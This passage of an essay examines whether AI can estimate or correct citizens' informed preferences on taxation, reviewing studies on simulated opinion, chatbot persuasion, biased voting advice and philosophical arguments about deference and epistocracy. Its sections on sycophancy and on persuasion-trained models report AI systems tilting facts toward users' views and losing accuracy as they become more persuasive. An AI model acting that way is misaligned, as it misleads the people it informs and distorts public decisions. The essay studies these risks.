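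Questions about policy matter more to a tax designer than questions about feelings toward the other party. GPT-5.1 did better on the policy questions, but its answers still moved in the opposite direction from the real participants' answers on 12 of the 47 proposals. That is a serious error rate if the purpose is to find out whether information would raise or lower support.

Wali and Tayyab suggest first holding a small deliberative poll with real people, then rejecting models whose opinions shift in the wrong direction and scaling down shifts that are too large. Testing models against real people is sensible, but the study's own results cast doubt on the scaling. The original questions referred to the opposing party's supporters as "those people". When the researchers named the party instead and left out independents, Gemini's shift shrank from 1.36 points to 0.34, fairly close to the human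 figure. A correction calculated from one wording would have been badly wrong for the other.

### Paying people to find out

A government could give a sample of real citizens a reason to inform themselves, instead of simulating informed ones. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes adding a bet to a vote. Suppose a ministry recruits 1,000 residents to choose between the current tax and a new one. Before voting, each resident predicts what share of the panel will support the new tax. The ministry pays her $500 minus $5 times the square of her error in percentage points, so she gets $480 if she is two points off and nothing if she is ten points off. The panel then votes, and the majority decides.

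One ballot rarely changes the result, but the bet gives each resident a personal reason to study the policy. If she expects others to learn how the new tax would affect families like hers, she can predict their votes better by learning it too. As long as the panel shares an error that someone could discover, she can improve her prediction by finding it. With large enough payments, people should keep learning until their remaining mistakes are unrelated to one another and cancel out in a large panel.

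The mechanism's results depend on what people expect others to do, and a panel may settle into a pattern in which its members learn less. But Camara and colleagues show that the mechanism does no worse than picking the option that looked best before anyone learned anything. The simple version with a majority vote requires strong extra assumptions. They also show that a related mechanism can recover the average value people place on a product, but no mechanism can offer the same guarantees for how many people would buy it at a given price. Similarly, a ministry may find it easier to learn how much residents value a tax on average than how many would support it at each rate.

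The mathematics also assumes that the ministry can spend as much as it likes and that each person can learn her own value at some finite cost. The second assumption is plausible for a new chatbot, the paper's main example, because a customer can try it, but much less plausible for a tax whose effects economists dispute. If everyone relies on the same mistaken study, their votes will share its error, and nobody will lose a bet by believing it.

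Unlike a deliberative poll, the bet doesn't require anyone to write a briefing, so organisers don't choose which facts people see. But it rewards people for predicting votes, which isn't quite the same as understanding a tax, so a resident might read opinion polls instead of studying the tax.

### How accurate an estimate must be

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on what the ministry does with it. A simulated debate that produces ten objections to a tax can be useful even if it gets public opinion completely wrong, provided people then check the objections. Jang and colleagues think surfacing arguments this way is more promising than simulating a public, though they haven't tested whether the arguments match those real citizens would raise.

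Estimating the level of informed support is much harder. Suppose a method puts informed support for a tax at 54.5%, and its errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance that a majority of an informed public would support the tax is about 93%. The chance is 67% if the standard deviation is 10 points, and 57% if it is 25 points. The errors of the Korean simulations imply a standard deviation slightly above 25 points. A simulation that imprecise is little better than a coin toss at predicting a close vote, and it couldn't detect a typical information effect of 6.5 points.

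Using predictions as votes would require even more. The invented model gives the informed renter a 62% chance of supporting the tax. If a system cast every such renter's vote for the tax, it would misrepresent the 38% who would not support it once informed, even if the model were perfect. When the ministry is setting one national tax, it can avoid this by adding up the probabilities instead.

For any of these uses, the method should predict how real people's preferences change when they learn the facts, on questions whose results weren't in its training data, and do so better than simple guesses such as no change. The ministry can test this only by informing some people. If it has a single tax to decide, it may as well use their answers directly, since a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points. A model is worth using when there are many questions. With 50 proposals,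 the ministry could inform people about ten of them, measure the model's errors on those, and use it for the other 40 only if the errors were small enough.

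## Can an AI correct false beliefs without steering opinion?

A chatbot could inform people far more cheaply than a weekend with experts could. It could ask the resident what share of income she thinks the top tenth receive, tell her the figure is 45%, not 30%, answer her questions, and then ask again what tax she wants. The ministry would not have to choose between following her mistake and guessing what she would want without it. But the same chatbot would talk to every voter about tax just before they answered, so any slant could shift the whole country's answers in one direction.

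### Arguing people out of economic mistakes

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how well a chatbot changes economic beliefs. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) about an economic view they held that most academic economists reject. They rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

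The researchers randomly varied what people saw before the conversation. One group saw a blank screen, and another saw a general note that AI can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth read a stronger version of this warning, with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

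Agreement fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced the drop by 28%, plus or minus about 12 points, and the milder one by 23%. After the blank screen, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. The general note made almost no difference.

Everyone in the study talked to ChatGPT about their misconception, so the study doesn't show how far agreement would have fallen without the conversation. The researchers chose people who agreed at least moderately with a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a lower answer the second time anyway. If this accounts for 0.3 points of the fall, the chatbot's effect was 0.9 points, and the stronger warning removed 38% of that effect.

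People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. This was reasonable, because the researchers had told the model to act as a "political persuasion expert" and to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect, though without fabricating evidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of economic beliefs, but it doesn't show how well a chatbot that only informs people would do.

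The warnings could skew the ministry's second survey. A party that expected to dislike the result could tell its supporters that the chatbot was biased, and they would then keep more of their false beliefs than other voters. The survey would combine one side's corrected preferences with the other side's uncorrected ones.

### Mistakes and disagreements with economists

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested six "misconceptions":

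- A government in financial difficulty should cut spending, as a household must.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because they cost factories and jobs.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Of the 2,414 people first surveyed, 93% held at least one of these views. DiGiuseppe and Robison call them misconceptions because they conflict with the consensus among orthodox academic economists, and they relied on GPT-4.1 to determine that consensus.

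Only some of the six are purely factual mistakes. Whether a particular tax cut raises enough revenue to cover its cost is a factual question, but whether a government *should* cut spending in hard times depends partly on values, such as how much debt it is fair to leave to the next generation. On trade, the alternative statement was that deficits "aren't automatically bad" because they can bring cheaper prices and more investment. Someone could accept that and still think the lost factory jobs matter more. If the chatbot persuaded that person to choose the alternative statement, the study would count it as a correction even if only their priorities had changed.

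Agreement among economists is good evidence about how rent control affects the housing supply, but much weaker evidence about whether a sitting tenant's security is worth the reduction in supply. An AI that uses "what economists think" as its standard can easily move from answering the first question to answering the second.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had less effect. Where the training and instructions increased persuasiveness, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

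According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the most persuasive arguments were packed with facts and evidence. One plausible explanation for the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of solid ones. If so, a system rewarded for changing minds has little incentive to stop when its good evidence is used up, even if falsehoods persuade no better than truths.

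The ministry should judge its chatbot by how many people know the relevant facts afterwards. If it chose by how many people changed their minds about tax, it would risk picking an inaccurate chatbot. It can't just make the chatbot as dull as possible, because the plain text on the estate tax left many readers misinformed. But the more persuasive the chatbot is, the more serious any slant becomes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

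### Deliberative polls as a standard

People ought to change their minds when they learn something relevant, so a change of opinion isn't in itself a sign of manipulation. Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as a standard for telling good influence from bad without first deciding which opinions are right. Their test, DeliberationBench, checks whether talking to a chatbot moves opinion on a set of proposals in the way that briefing and discussion did in the polls. If so, they count this as initial evidence that the influence is legitimate.

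The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls and recruited 4,088 people to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel, and the rest discussed one of 12 policy topics. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and the policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

After the chats, support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the policy conversations probably caused it. Individual ratings on the political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale. The six models had nearly the same effect.

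Unlike the deliberative polls, the chats didn't bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinion on the political questions rose by 0.11 points, compared with a fall of 0.13 in the polls, although the rise wasn't clearly different from the change in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same.

A chatbot can also push opinion in one direction even when its effects across proposals follow the same pattern as those of deliberation. Suppose deliberation changes average support for three taxes by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot changes it by +3, +2 and +1. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, yet the chatbot has increased support for every tax, including the one that lost support in deliberation. A ministry would have to compare the size and direction of each change as well as the correlation.

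The standard also has flaws. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no briefing is free of bias and that a chatbot may sometimes inform people better than the poll did. They advise against training models to score well on the test. The test measures opinions, not knowledge, so a chatbot could match the poll results without correcting people's false beliefs.

### Telling people what they want to hear

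Hewitt and colleagues suggest that opinions failed to converge because of *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, though they didn't test this. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a simple model of how this could happen, in which the AI shifts its message in the direction the user already leans. Suppose the AI has evidence that the top tenth receive 45% of income, but tells a man who dislikes redistribution 40% and a woman who favours it 50%. If both know about the five-point tilt, they can correct for it and agree on 45%, but if neither does, they remain ten points apart.

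Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, are less optimistic about users who know that an AI's advice is tilted. In their model, an AI that weighs both accuracy and how well off its user feels tilts its advice and makes it depend less on the facts. If it tells the man "about 40%" whether the truth is 38% or 45%, he can't work out the truth by adding five points. Users who don't expect the tilt do worse, because they mistake agreement for information, and their politics distort their factual beliefs.

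In this model, better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. This is a flaw in a tool meant to correct misperceptions, because the people with the most to learn get the least help. The distortion also matters most when someone's politics and prior beliefs conflict. For example, a man who opposes redistribution may suspect that inequality is high. If the chatbot reassures him that it isn't, it may remove the belief that could have changed his vote.

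These results are theoretical, so they can't show how large the tilt is in any actual chatbot. But Egorov and Sonin also show how to measure how much an AI responds to the facts, by varying users' stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. Auditors could apply the idea by posing as users who give the same guess about the top tenth but different political views, and checking that the chatbot gives all of them the same figure.

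### Steering with true facts

A chatbot that never lies or flatters can still steer people by choosing which facts to give them. Suppose a voter holds ten false beliefs, five of which each lower the tax rate she wants by four points, while the other five each raise it by four points. Correcting all ten would leave her preferred rate unchanged, but correcting only the first five would raise it by 20 points.

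The warnings in the ChatGPT experiment worked in a similar way. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only facts and real photographs. Republicans read about left-leaning material in the training data, and Democrats read about right-leaning material. In the stronger version, Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both groups became more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

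A slant can also arise without anyone choosing it. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models which party 36,300 invented voters should support in Japan's February 2026 election. The voters' positions on 12 policy issues changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details such as gender and region changed them by at most 7 points. Good voting advice should follow roughly this pattern, but the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though other parties held similar positions on those issues.

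The likely cause was the sources the models could reach. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) explains that the party's newspaper, Akahata, is free to read online, while Japan's major news outlets block AI companies' web crawlers. The party's website and newspaper were among the sources the models cited most, and the models treated the newspaper as ordinary journalism. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, and a direct test would repeat the questions with those sites removed from the search results. Hall adds in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that models designed to avoid accusations of bias often repeat political claims instead of evaluating them.

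The slant doesn't always favour the left. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change. For a slim majority, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and the gains were largest among people with little education or interest in politics. But it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did. Atkinson and Saproza consider such biases extremely difficult to trace.

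A tax chatbot that searches the web could have the same problem if one side's think tanks publish free reports while the best evidence against their claims is behind a paywall. The ministry could reduce the risk by setting the list of sources in advance and publishing it.

Governments may also choose strategically which facts to share. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policy and can pay to change public opinion, including by providing information. The cost rises disproportionately with the size of the change. Because the elite may want the opposite policy next year, whenever it changes opinion, it moves it towards an even split, where a small change is enough to reverse the majority. Cheaper persuasion speeds up this shift.

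If an elite has a rival, each side also wants to move opinion so far that the other won't pay to reverse it. Suppose that moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*², and getting the policy it wants is worth 400 to the rival. The rival will pay to move opinion by up to 20 points, so it won't try to overturn a majority above 70%. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, the rival will pay for up to 40 points, and only a majority above 90% is safe. Cheaper persuasion can make opinion either more divided or more uniform, depending on which incentive is stronger.

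Kunievsky's model is too simple in assuming that elites can change opinion as much as their resources allow. The ChatGPT experiment suggests that opponents can make persuasion less effective with a single paragraph. But the model doesn't assume that elites are selfish, so even a well-meaning ministry has a reason to correct the false beliefs that stand in the way of its preferred tax and to delay correcting the others.

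### Two rules for false beliefs

Two 2026 papers propose general rules for how AI should treat the facts behind people's preferences. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) include factual accuracy in a minimum standard that no preference can override, along with honesty, competence and respect for the law. They argue that people say they want accurate AI but reward answers that match what they already believe, so a system trained on approval will repeat their misconceptions. Under their rule, a chatbot must give the correct figure of 45% even if most residents would rather hear 30%.

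Their honesty rule forbids lies, even for the user's own good, and answers that are "strategically incomplete" or that distort confidence to win approval. A chatbot therefore couldn't exaggerate inequality to persuade the resident to support a more equal country, even if she would probably be happier in one. Kazeev and Phan want AI to adapt to people's values on questions where no external benchmark shows that one side is right and both sides are compatible with the floor, such as how equal a country should be.

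Selective correction is harder for them. They allow an AI the same freedom as an honest doctor in "framing, emphasis, staging of information", but they give no clear test for when emphasis becomes strategic incompleteness. A chatbot that corrected five of a voter's ten mistakes could be described as doing either.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, look at what happens to the user's beliefs. Their rule of *epistemic integrity* applies to every belief that influences a person's preferences:

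expected error after the interaction ≤ error before it

The rule covers factual error but not moral disagreement. Kanwal and Tran also urge caution where reliable evidence is limited. An AI is allowed but not required to reduce people's errors, so a chatbot that said nothing to the resident would comply, and she would still believe the figure was 30%.

The rule also forbids making any single belief less accurate on average. The American lesson on social mobility might fail, since it could correct one belief while making another worse. But the rule would allow correcting only the five mistakes that favour low taxes, because none of the voter's errors would grow.

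Kanwal and Tran's separate rule of *bounded influence* might catch that case. It limits how far and how fast an AI may change someone's preferences compared with a baseline. If the baseline is an AI that says nothing, the rule could also block an honest correction, since one true figure can move the resident's preferred tax from 25% to 57%. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with context and mention a human tutor as a possible one in education. A balanced briefing would be a better baseline for a tax survey, because the limit would then apply only to what the chatbot added.

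### When the statistic is disputed

The income share of the top 1% in the United States is a hard case for both rules. The World Inequality Database puts it at about 19% before tax, and Auten and Splinter put it at about 14%. The table shows how a voter's error changes, in percentage points, if a chatbot persuades her of either figure.

| She believes | The chatbot persuades her it is | Her error if 19% is right | Her error if 14% is right |
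|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 19% | 35 → 0 | 40 → 5 |
| 54% | 14% | 35 → 5 | 40 → 0 |
| 16% | 19% | 3 → 0 | 2 → 5 |
| 16% | 14% | 3 → 5 | 2 → 0 |

Only the voter who believes 54% is sure to end up closer to the truth. Kanwal and Tran's rule can't settle the other voter's case until someone chooses the standard, and their call for caution suggests leaving her belief alone.

Kazeev and Phan would say that accuracy is judged against the facts, but it isn't yet settled how much business owners hide from the tax office. Their honesty rule is more useful here, because a chatbot that stated 19% as fact would overstate its confidence. It should give both figures and explain why they differ.

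Someone must still decide which estimates count. In the ChatGPT experiment, the model's output determined what counted as agreement among economists, and participants had no way to challenge it. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor, with reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can contest it. For income statistics, the ministry could ask the two rival research teams to agree on a defensible range. A chatbot would then correct only beliefs outside that range and show everyone else the range.

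### What would count as a fair correction

To correct the resident fairly, the chatbot would first check that she really believes the 30% figure and that her choice of tax depends on it. It would then tell her the best estimate or range, with its sources, and answer her questions. It would be instructed to inform her, not persuade her, and it wouldn't tell her what share the top tenth ought to have. Afterwards, it would ask her for the figure again before asking about the tax.

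People who disagree about redistribution should choose the list of facts together, before anyone knows how those facts affect opinion. The list should include facts about inequality and facts that count against higher taxes, such as evidence on how people respond to tax increases. Every resident should get the same list, whatever their politics.

The ministry could then test for steering. It could let supporters of redistribution build one chatbot from the agreed list and opponents build another, and randomly assign residents to one of the two. If residents know the facts equally well afterwards but ask for an average tax of 55% after one chatbot and 30% after the other, most of the difference comes from the presentation. If the averages are 43% and 41%, the presentation matters much less, although both chatbots could still be missing a fact that the list left out. The ministry should publish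 the gap along with the result, as pollsters do with a margin of error.

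## Do citizens have a claim to deference even when they are mistaken?

Some residents will keep a false belief after a fair correction, and others will never talk to the chatbot. If the resident who asked for a 25% tax is one of them, the ministry has to decide whether her request still counts. *Deference* means letting people's stated preferences determine policy even when those preferences are based on factual mistakes. Some philosophers think the government owes citizens deference whether or not it produces good policy.

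### Equal standing

Unlike a shopper's mistake, the resident's affects everyone who has to pay the tax, so she can't claim deference by saying it is her own business. Estlund (2019) points out in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that citizens in a democracy are partly ruled by others, because the minority has to obey laws it voted against. Democracy offers *symmetrical subjection*, in which nobody has legal power over another person that the other doesn't have over them.

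Other philosophers have tried to explain why this symmetry matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, Peter Singer argues that people who insist on their own plan for a shared society each claim to be its dictator. He considers equal votes a fair compromise because everyone gives up the same claim. Jeremy Waldron similarly holds that an equal say respects each person's point of view when people disagree.

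Thomas Christiano bases democracy on *public equality*, the idea that people should be able to see that the state treats them as equals. People are biased and often wrong about each other's interests, so they can't easily tell whether a tax treats everyone fairly, but they can see whether everyone has an equal vote.

These arguments work better for disagreements about values than for factual errors. The resident is simply wrong about the top tenth's share, and has no considered view about it that calls for a compromise. If the ministry could correct that error and leave the rest of her judgement alone, it is hard to see how that would disrespect her. But a ballot doesn't list the voter's beliefs and aims separately, so someone would have to decide which part of her vote was the mistake. Officials who want a higher tax would more easily find mistakes whose correction supports one.

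Equal standing also gives her a claim to an equal vote, but that doesn't oblige the government to obey every survey. If nobody told her that the ministry's questionnaire would settle the tax, and she can still vote the government out, officials may depart from her answer without taking away her say. But if an AI system sets the tax directly from the questionnaire, her answer works as a vote and deserves the same protection as a ballot.

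### Could everyone accept rule by the better informed?

*Epistocracy* means giving more political power to people who know more. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. David Estlund objects that political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, meaning roughly all those that aren't unreasonable. He argues that educated voters may share biases because they are wealthy, white or otherwise privileged, and that giving them extra votes is illegitimate if a reasonable citizen could suspect such biases, even if nobody has proved them.

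A quiz on capital gains tax could create such a bias, because people often learn about a tax when they have to pay it. Suppose 20 of 100 residents own shares, and 15 of them pass the quiz and can vote, along with 15 of the other 80. Shareholders would be a fifth of the population but half of the new electorate, even if every question was fair. Ingham and Wiens argue more generally in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that selecting voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased group.

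The philosopher Jason Brennan, epistocracy's best-known defender, replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to universal equal suffrage. He also argues that some forms of epistocracy avoid the objection.

### How sensible is the public as a whole?

Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires democracy to do better than chance, since otherwise we could use a fair lottery. So his case for deference allows voters to make some mistakes, as long as they are right often enough to beat chance.

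Whether a mistaken public can pass that test depends on whether people make the same mistake. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with a correct answer, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. This result is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Marquis de Condorcet.

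The political scientist Benjamin Page argues that poorly informed people can form opinions that reflect their values by taking cues from others, and that many errors offset one another in a large sample. Collective opinion can then be stable, coherent and responsive to new information even though individuals know little. He also warns against screening out people who know less, because this biases the results against minorities and people on lower incomes. Christiano's *The basis of political equality* (2021) likewise rejects the crude picture of the uninformed voter and describes participation as collaborative.

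Beliefs about inequality are a difficult case for Page because people often err in the same direction. In the Swiss survey, 94% of people overestimated the top 1%'s share of income, and averaging their answers doesn't remove a shared error. Cues might still help, since a voter who follows a well-informed trade union can choose a suitable tax without knowing anyone's share of income.

Somin (2010), in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance*, replies that such shortcuts require background knowledge that many voters lack. For instance, a voter who wants to punish a government for bad results has to know which results it controls. In May 2009, only 24% of Americans knew that the "cap and trade" bill, a major climate proposal, concerned the environment, while 46% thought it was about health care or Wall Street.

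Page can cite the statistical estimates of informed opinion, in which overall support shifted by only 6.5 points on average. A much better-informed public would often want roughly the same policies. But Ahlstrom-Vij reports Scott Althaus's estimates for seven topics, including health care and abortion, and individual opinions shifted most on fiscal questions, by 15.7 points. Some of these shifts cancel out in the total, but deference may take policy further from what informed citizens would want on taxes than on other subjects.

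### A right to competent decisions

The resident's neighbours also have claims. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts. Enforcing its verdict would be unjust even if the defendant happened to be guilty or the jury had decided its other cases well.

Under Brennan's *competence principle*, nobody should lose property or liberty, or have their prospects seriously changed by force, because others decided incompetently or unreasonably. Elections can have all of these effects, so he would limit voting to citizens who are competent enough. He concedes that this seems to fail Estlund's acceptability requirement. He thinks restricted and universal suffrage may both be unjust, but that restricted suffrage is less so.

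The jury comparison supports informing voters better than it supports replacing their votes. A court that discovers an inattentive jury can order a new trial, but it doesn't estimate what the jurors would have decided if they had listened and then enforce that. Courts also try to remove jurors who stand to gain from the verdict, whereas a quiz removes only uninformed voters, even though almost everyone has a personal stake in income tax.

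Estlund accepts that Brennan's challenge needs an answer. Democracies deny the vote to children, apparently because children would choose badly and adults would do much better. If a large enough gap in competence justifies excluding children, defenders of equal votes must explain why the competence required to vote shouldn't be set higher. Estlund thinks they may be able to explain this, but doesn't do so in that paper.

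One possible answer is that an age limit applies to everyone in turn and requires no judgement about anyone's views. A quiz could exclude the same person at 30, 50 and 70, and it would give whoever wrote the questions some power over the result.

### Counting the votes people would have cast

Modelled democracy, which counts people's estimated informed votes, wouldn't exclude anyone. Brennan calls a similar idea "government by simulated oracle" and classes it as epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij rejects that label because everyone still takes part. He argues that the model can meet Estlund's requirement, which a voting test fails, because it also adjusts for characteristics such as income and race.

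But taking part isn't the same as having equal influence. Consider a simplified model that draws the best-fitting straight line relating quiz scores to support for a tax, then reads off the level of support at full marks. Suppose a third of voters score zero, a third get half marks and a third get full marks. Working through the formula for the line gives each voter's influence on the result:

| Quiz score | Influence on the result |
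|---|---|
| Full marks | 2.5 votes |
| Half marks | 1 vote |
| Zero | −0.5 votes |

The negative number is correct. If more people with low scores support the tax, the left end of the line rises and the right end falls. A voter who scored zero and wants the tax would therefore do better to say she opposes it. Real models are more complicated, but estimates in them of what informed people want must also come mainly from data on informed people. This is asymmetrical by Estlund's test, because the top scorer has more power over the others than they have over her.

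Ahlstrom-Vij's more basic reply is that voting is only a means. On this view, rule by the people is valuable because it makes government more likely to follow people's preferences, and their real preferences are their informed ones. If a model tracks those better than ordinary votes do, nothing important is lost when people stop voting in the ordinary way.

The main evidence for this view of preferences is an argument from regret. Suppose a man supports cutting immigration only because he wrongly thinks it will help the economy. When he discovers the mistake, his own past support troubles him more than a stranger's does. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this is because the man acted against what he really preferred all along. A simpler explanation is that he feels responsible for his own vote but not the stranger's. He also feels this regret only after learning the facts and changing his mind, whereas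 the model would change his vote before either had happened.

Christiano could reply that an equal vote transmits people's preferences and also publicly shows them that they count equally, which a citizen can't see in a model that gives her the influence of minus half a vote. Estlund could reply that a reasonable citizen may doubt whether the model separates the effects of knowledge from those of class or ideology, especially after seeing how much the estimates for the 2016 referendum depended on one variable.

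Even if voting is only a means, it is partly a means of correcting the government. Suppose a new tax ruins a shopkeeper. In an ordinary election, she can vote against the government without understanding economics. In an election based on modelled preferences, the system would replace her protest with what a better-informed shopkeeper would probably say. Ahlstrom-Vij acknowledges that parties would compete for modelled preferences and that movements based on ignorance would get less attention. But if the model had underestimated the harm to shopkeepers, their complaints might look like ignorance.

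It would also be hard to trace the tax back to anyone's vote. Observers can recount paper ballots by hand, but they would find it much harder to check the referendum model, which has 67 parameters. Remain received 48.1% of the vote, so adding even the smallest of the three estimated shifts, 2.5 points, would have given it a narrow victory with 50.6%. Leave voters would have had to accept that they had lost a referendum in which most people voted their way. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging several reasonable models, but someone would still have to decide which models were reasonable.

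Ahlstrom-Vij expects people to accept such results because each voter would get a long interview about their views and feedback on their knowledge. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people obey laws more willingly when they feel that someone has listened to them, even if they don't get their way. But his findings don't show that people would accept it if they learned that a model had counted their answer as its opposite, which is different from losing after a fair hearing.

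Language models raise similar problems when they are used to stand in for voters. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) review projects that train language models to predict a person's political preferences and represent that person in a collective decision. They conclude that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, because some parts of the process are valuable in themselves and because people with competing interests need fair and transparent procedures. They see more promise in using the models to help citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

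### What an informed public would decide

In the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal of *well-ordered science*, research priorities match what citizens would choose after informed deliberation, even if that deliberation never takes place.

In *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, Keren compares following the choice an informed majority would make with a medical case. If doctors are certain that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would refuse a blood transfusion, they should withhold it, even if it would serve his interests. Withholding it respects the patient's values at his own expense. Following an informed majority's hypothetical choice is different, because it can sacrifice some people's interests to other people's values.

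Actual majority votes can do that too. Keren replies that a community's actual decisions have an authority that its hypothetical ones lack, much as a contract binds people who signed it but not people who merely would have. So what an informed public would decide is only evidence about which policy is best.

That evidence can help explain why the public and experts disagree. Suppose the public wants a 25% tax and economists recommend 57%. If an informed sample of the public chooses 55%, the gap probably comes from facts the public lacks. If the sample chooses 27%, the economists may have different interests or values from everyone else. The ministry could publish either result before a vote without substituting it for the vote.

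### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Christiano would let citizens choose society's aims and leave legislators to devise the means. Brennan discusses this proposal in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), comparing the citizen to a yacht owner who chooses the destination while the captain steers. The owner can tell whether the yacht has reached Bermuda or Haiti. Voters who elect a party to reduce unemployment can't judge its work so easily, because if unemployment doubles, the party may have failed or it may have prevented something worse.

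Brennan also doubts that people can choose sensible aims without knowing what they would have to give up for each. The flat tax example supports him. Suppose citizens vote that the top tenth should end up with 25% of income and that average income should fall by no more than 5%. In this imaginary country, the top tenth receive 45% before tax, and every five points of tax reduce average income by 1%, so no flat tax could meet both aims.

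| Tax rate | Top tenth's share after tax | Fall in average income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 0% |
| 25% | 36% | 5% |
| 40% | 31% | 8% |
| 57% | 25% | 11% |

Reaching the target for the top tenth takes a 57% tax, but the limit on lost income allows only 25%. An expert who chose between the target and the limit would be deciding most of what people disagree about. Citizens needed the table to see that their aims conflicted, so they needed facts about the means before they could settle on an aim.

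The ministry could publish the table and let people vote for a row. That keeps much of Christiano's division of labor, since experts work out the consequences and citizens weigh them. It works less well if economists disagree about the numbers. It also doesn't suit the resident who objects on principle to any rate above 25%, since the rate itself matters to him.

Even with agreed facts, asking about aims can give a different answer from asking about policy. Keren describes a voting paradox that three well-informed residents could produce:

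| | Is inequality too high? | If it is too high, should the tax rise? | Should the tax rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Paul | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Omar would rather reduce inequality through better schools, and Paul isn't worried about inequality. A system that combined the majority's answers to the first two questions would raise the tax, but a direct vote would reject the increase. No one has made a factual mistake, so correcting beliefs can't settle which result to follow.

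The economist Robin Hanson would replace the experts with a market. In his proposal to "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and traders bet on how high it will be with and without a proposed law. The law passes if market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare. If it doesn't pass, bets that assumed it would are cancelled. Someone who knows that a tax would do more harm than others think can profit by betting against it, so voters don't have to identify the best economist.

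The measure must still specify how much average income is worth sacrificing for equality, a choice the tax table left open. Market prices can also make a policy look harmful when it only coincides with trouble. If governments raise taxes mainly when they expect a recession, traders will predict lower welfare with the tax, even if the tax itself does no harm.

An older debate concerns whether elected representatives should be *delegates*, who vote as their constituents instruct, or *trustees*, who use their own judgement on their constituents' behalf. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. Six years later he withdrew from the contest for the seat when it was clear he would lose. Landa and Pevnick (2019) even defend representative democracy as a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.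 But a trustee's power depends on regular elections in which every voter's actual ballot counts. An AI system that replaced those ballots would be as free as a trustee to use its own judgement, but it would not risk being voted out.

### Do people want correction?

Correction would be easier to defend if citizens had agreed to it. Blesse and colleagues surveyed 3,066 Germans in 2025 and published the results in May 2026. In the control group, 62% wanted the government to provide regular information about social inequality, even after being reminded that taxes would pay for it.

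The researchers told another randomly chosen group that, in 63% of cases, such information has no effect on average support for redistribution. This figure comes from Marino and colleagues' count of statistically insignificant results, which overstates how often information fails. The message did change people's expectations, raising the share who thought "no effect" was the most common outcome from 46% to 63%. But support for government information fell by only 2.3 points, which chance could easily explain, and an index of five measures of support barely moved.

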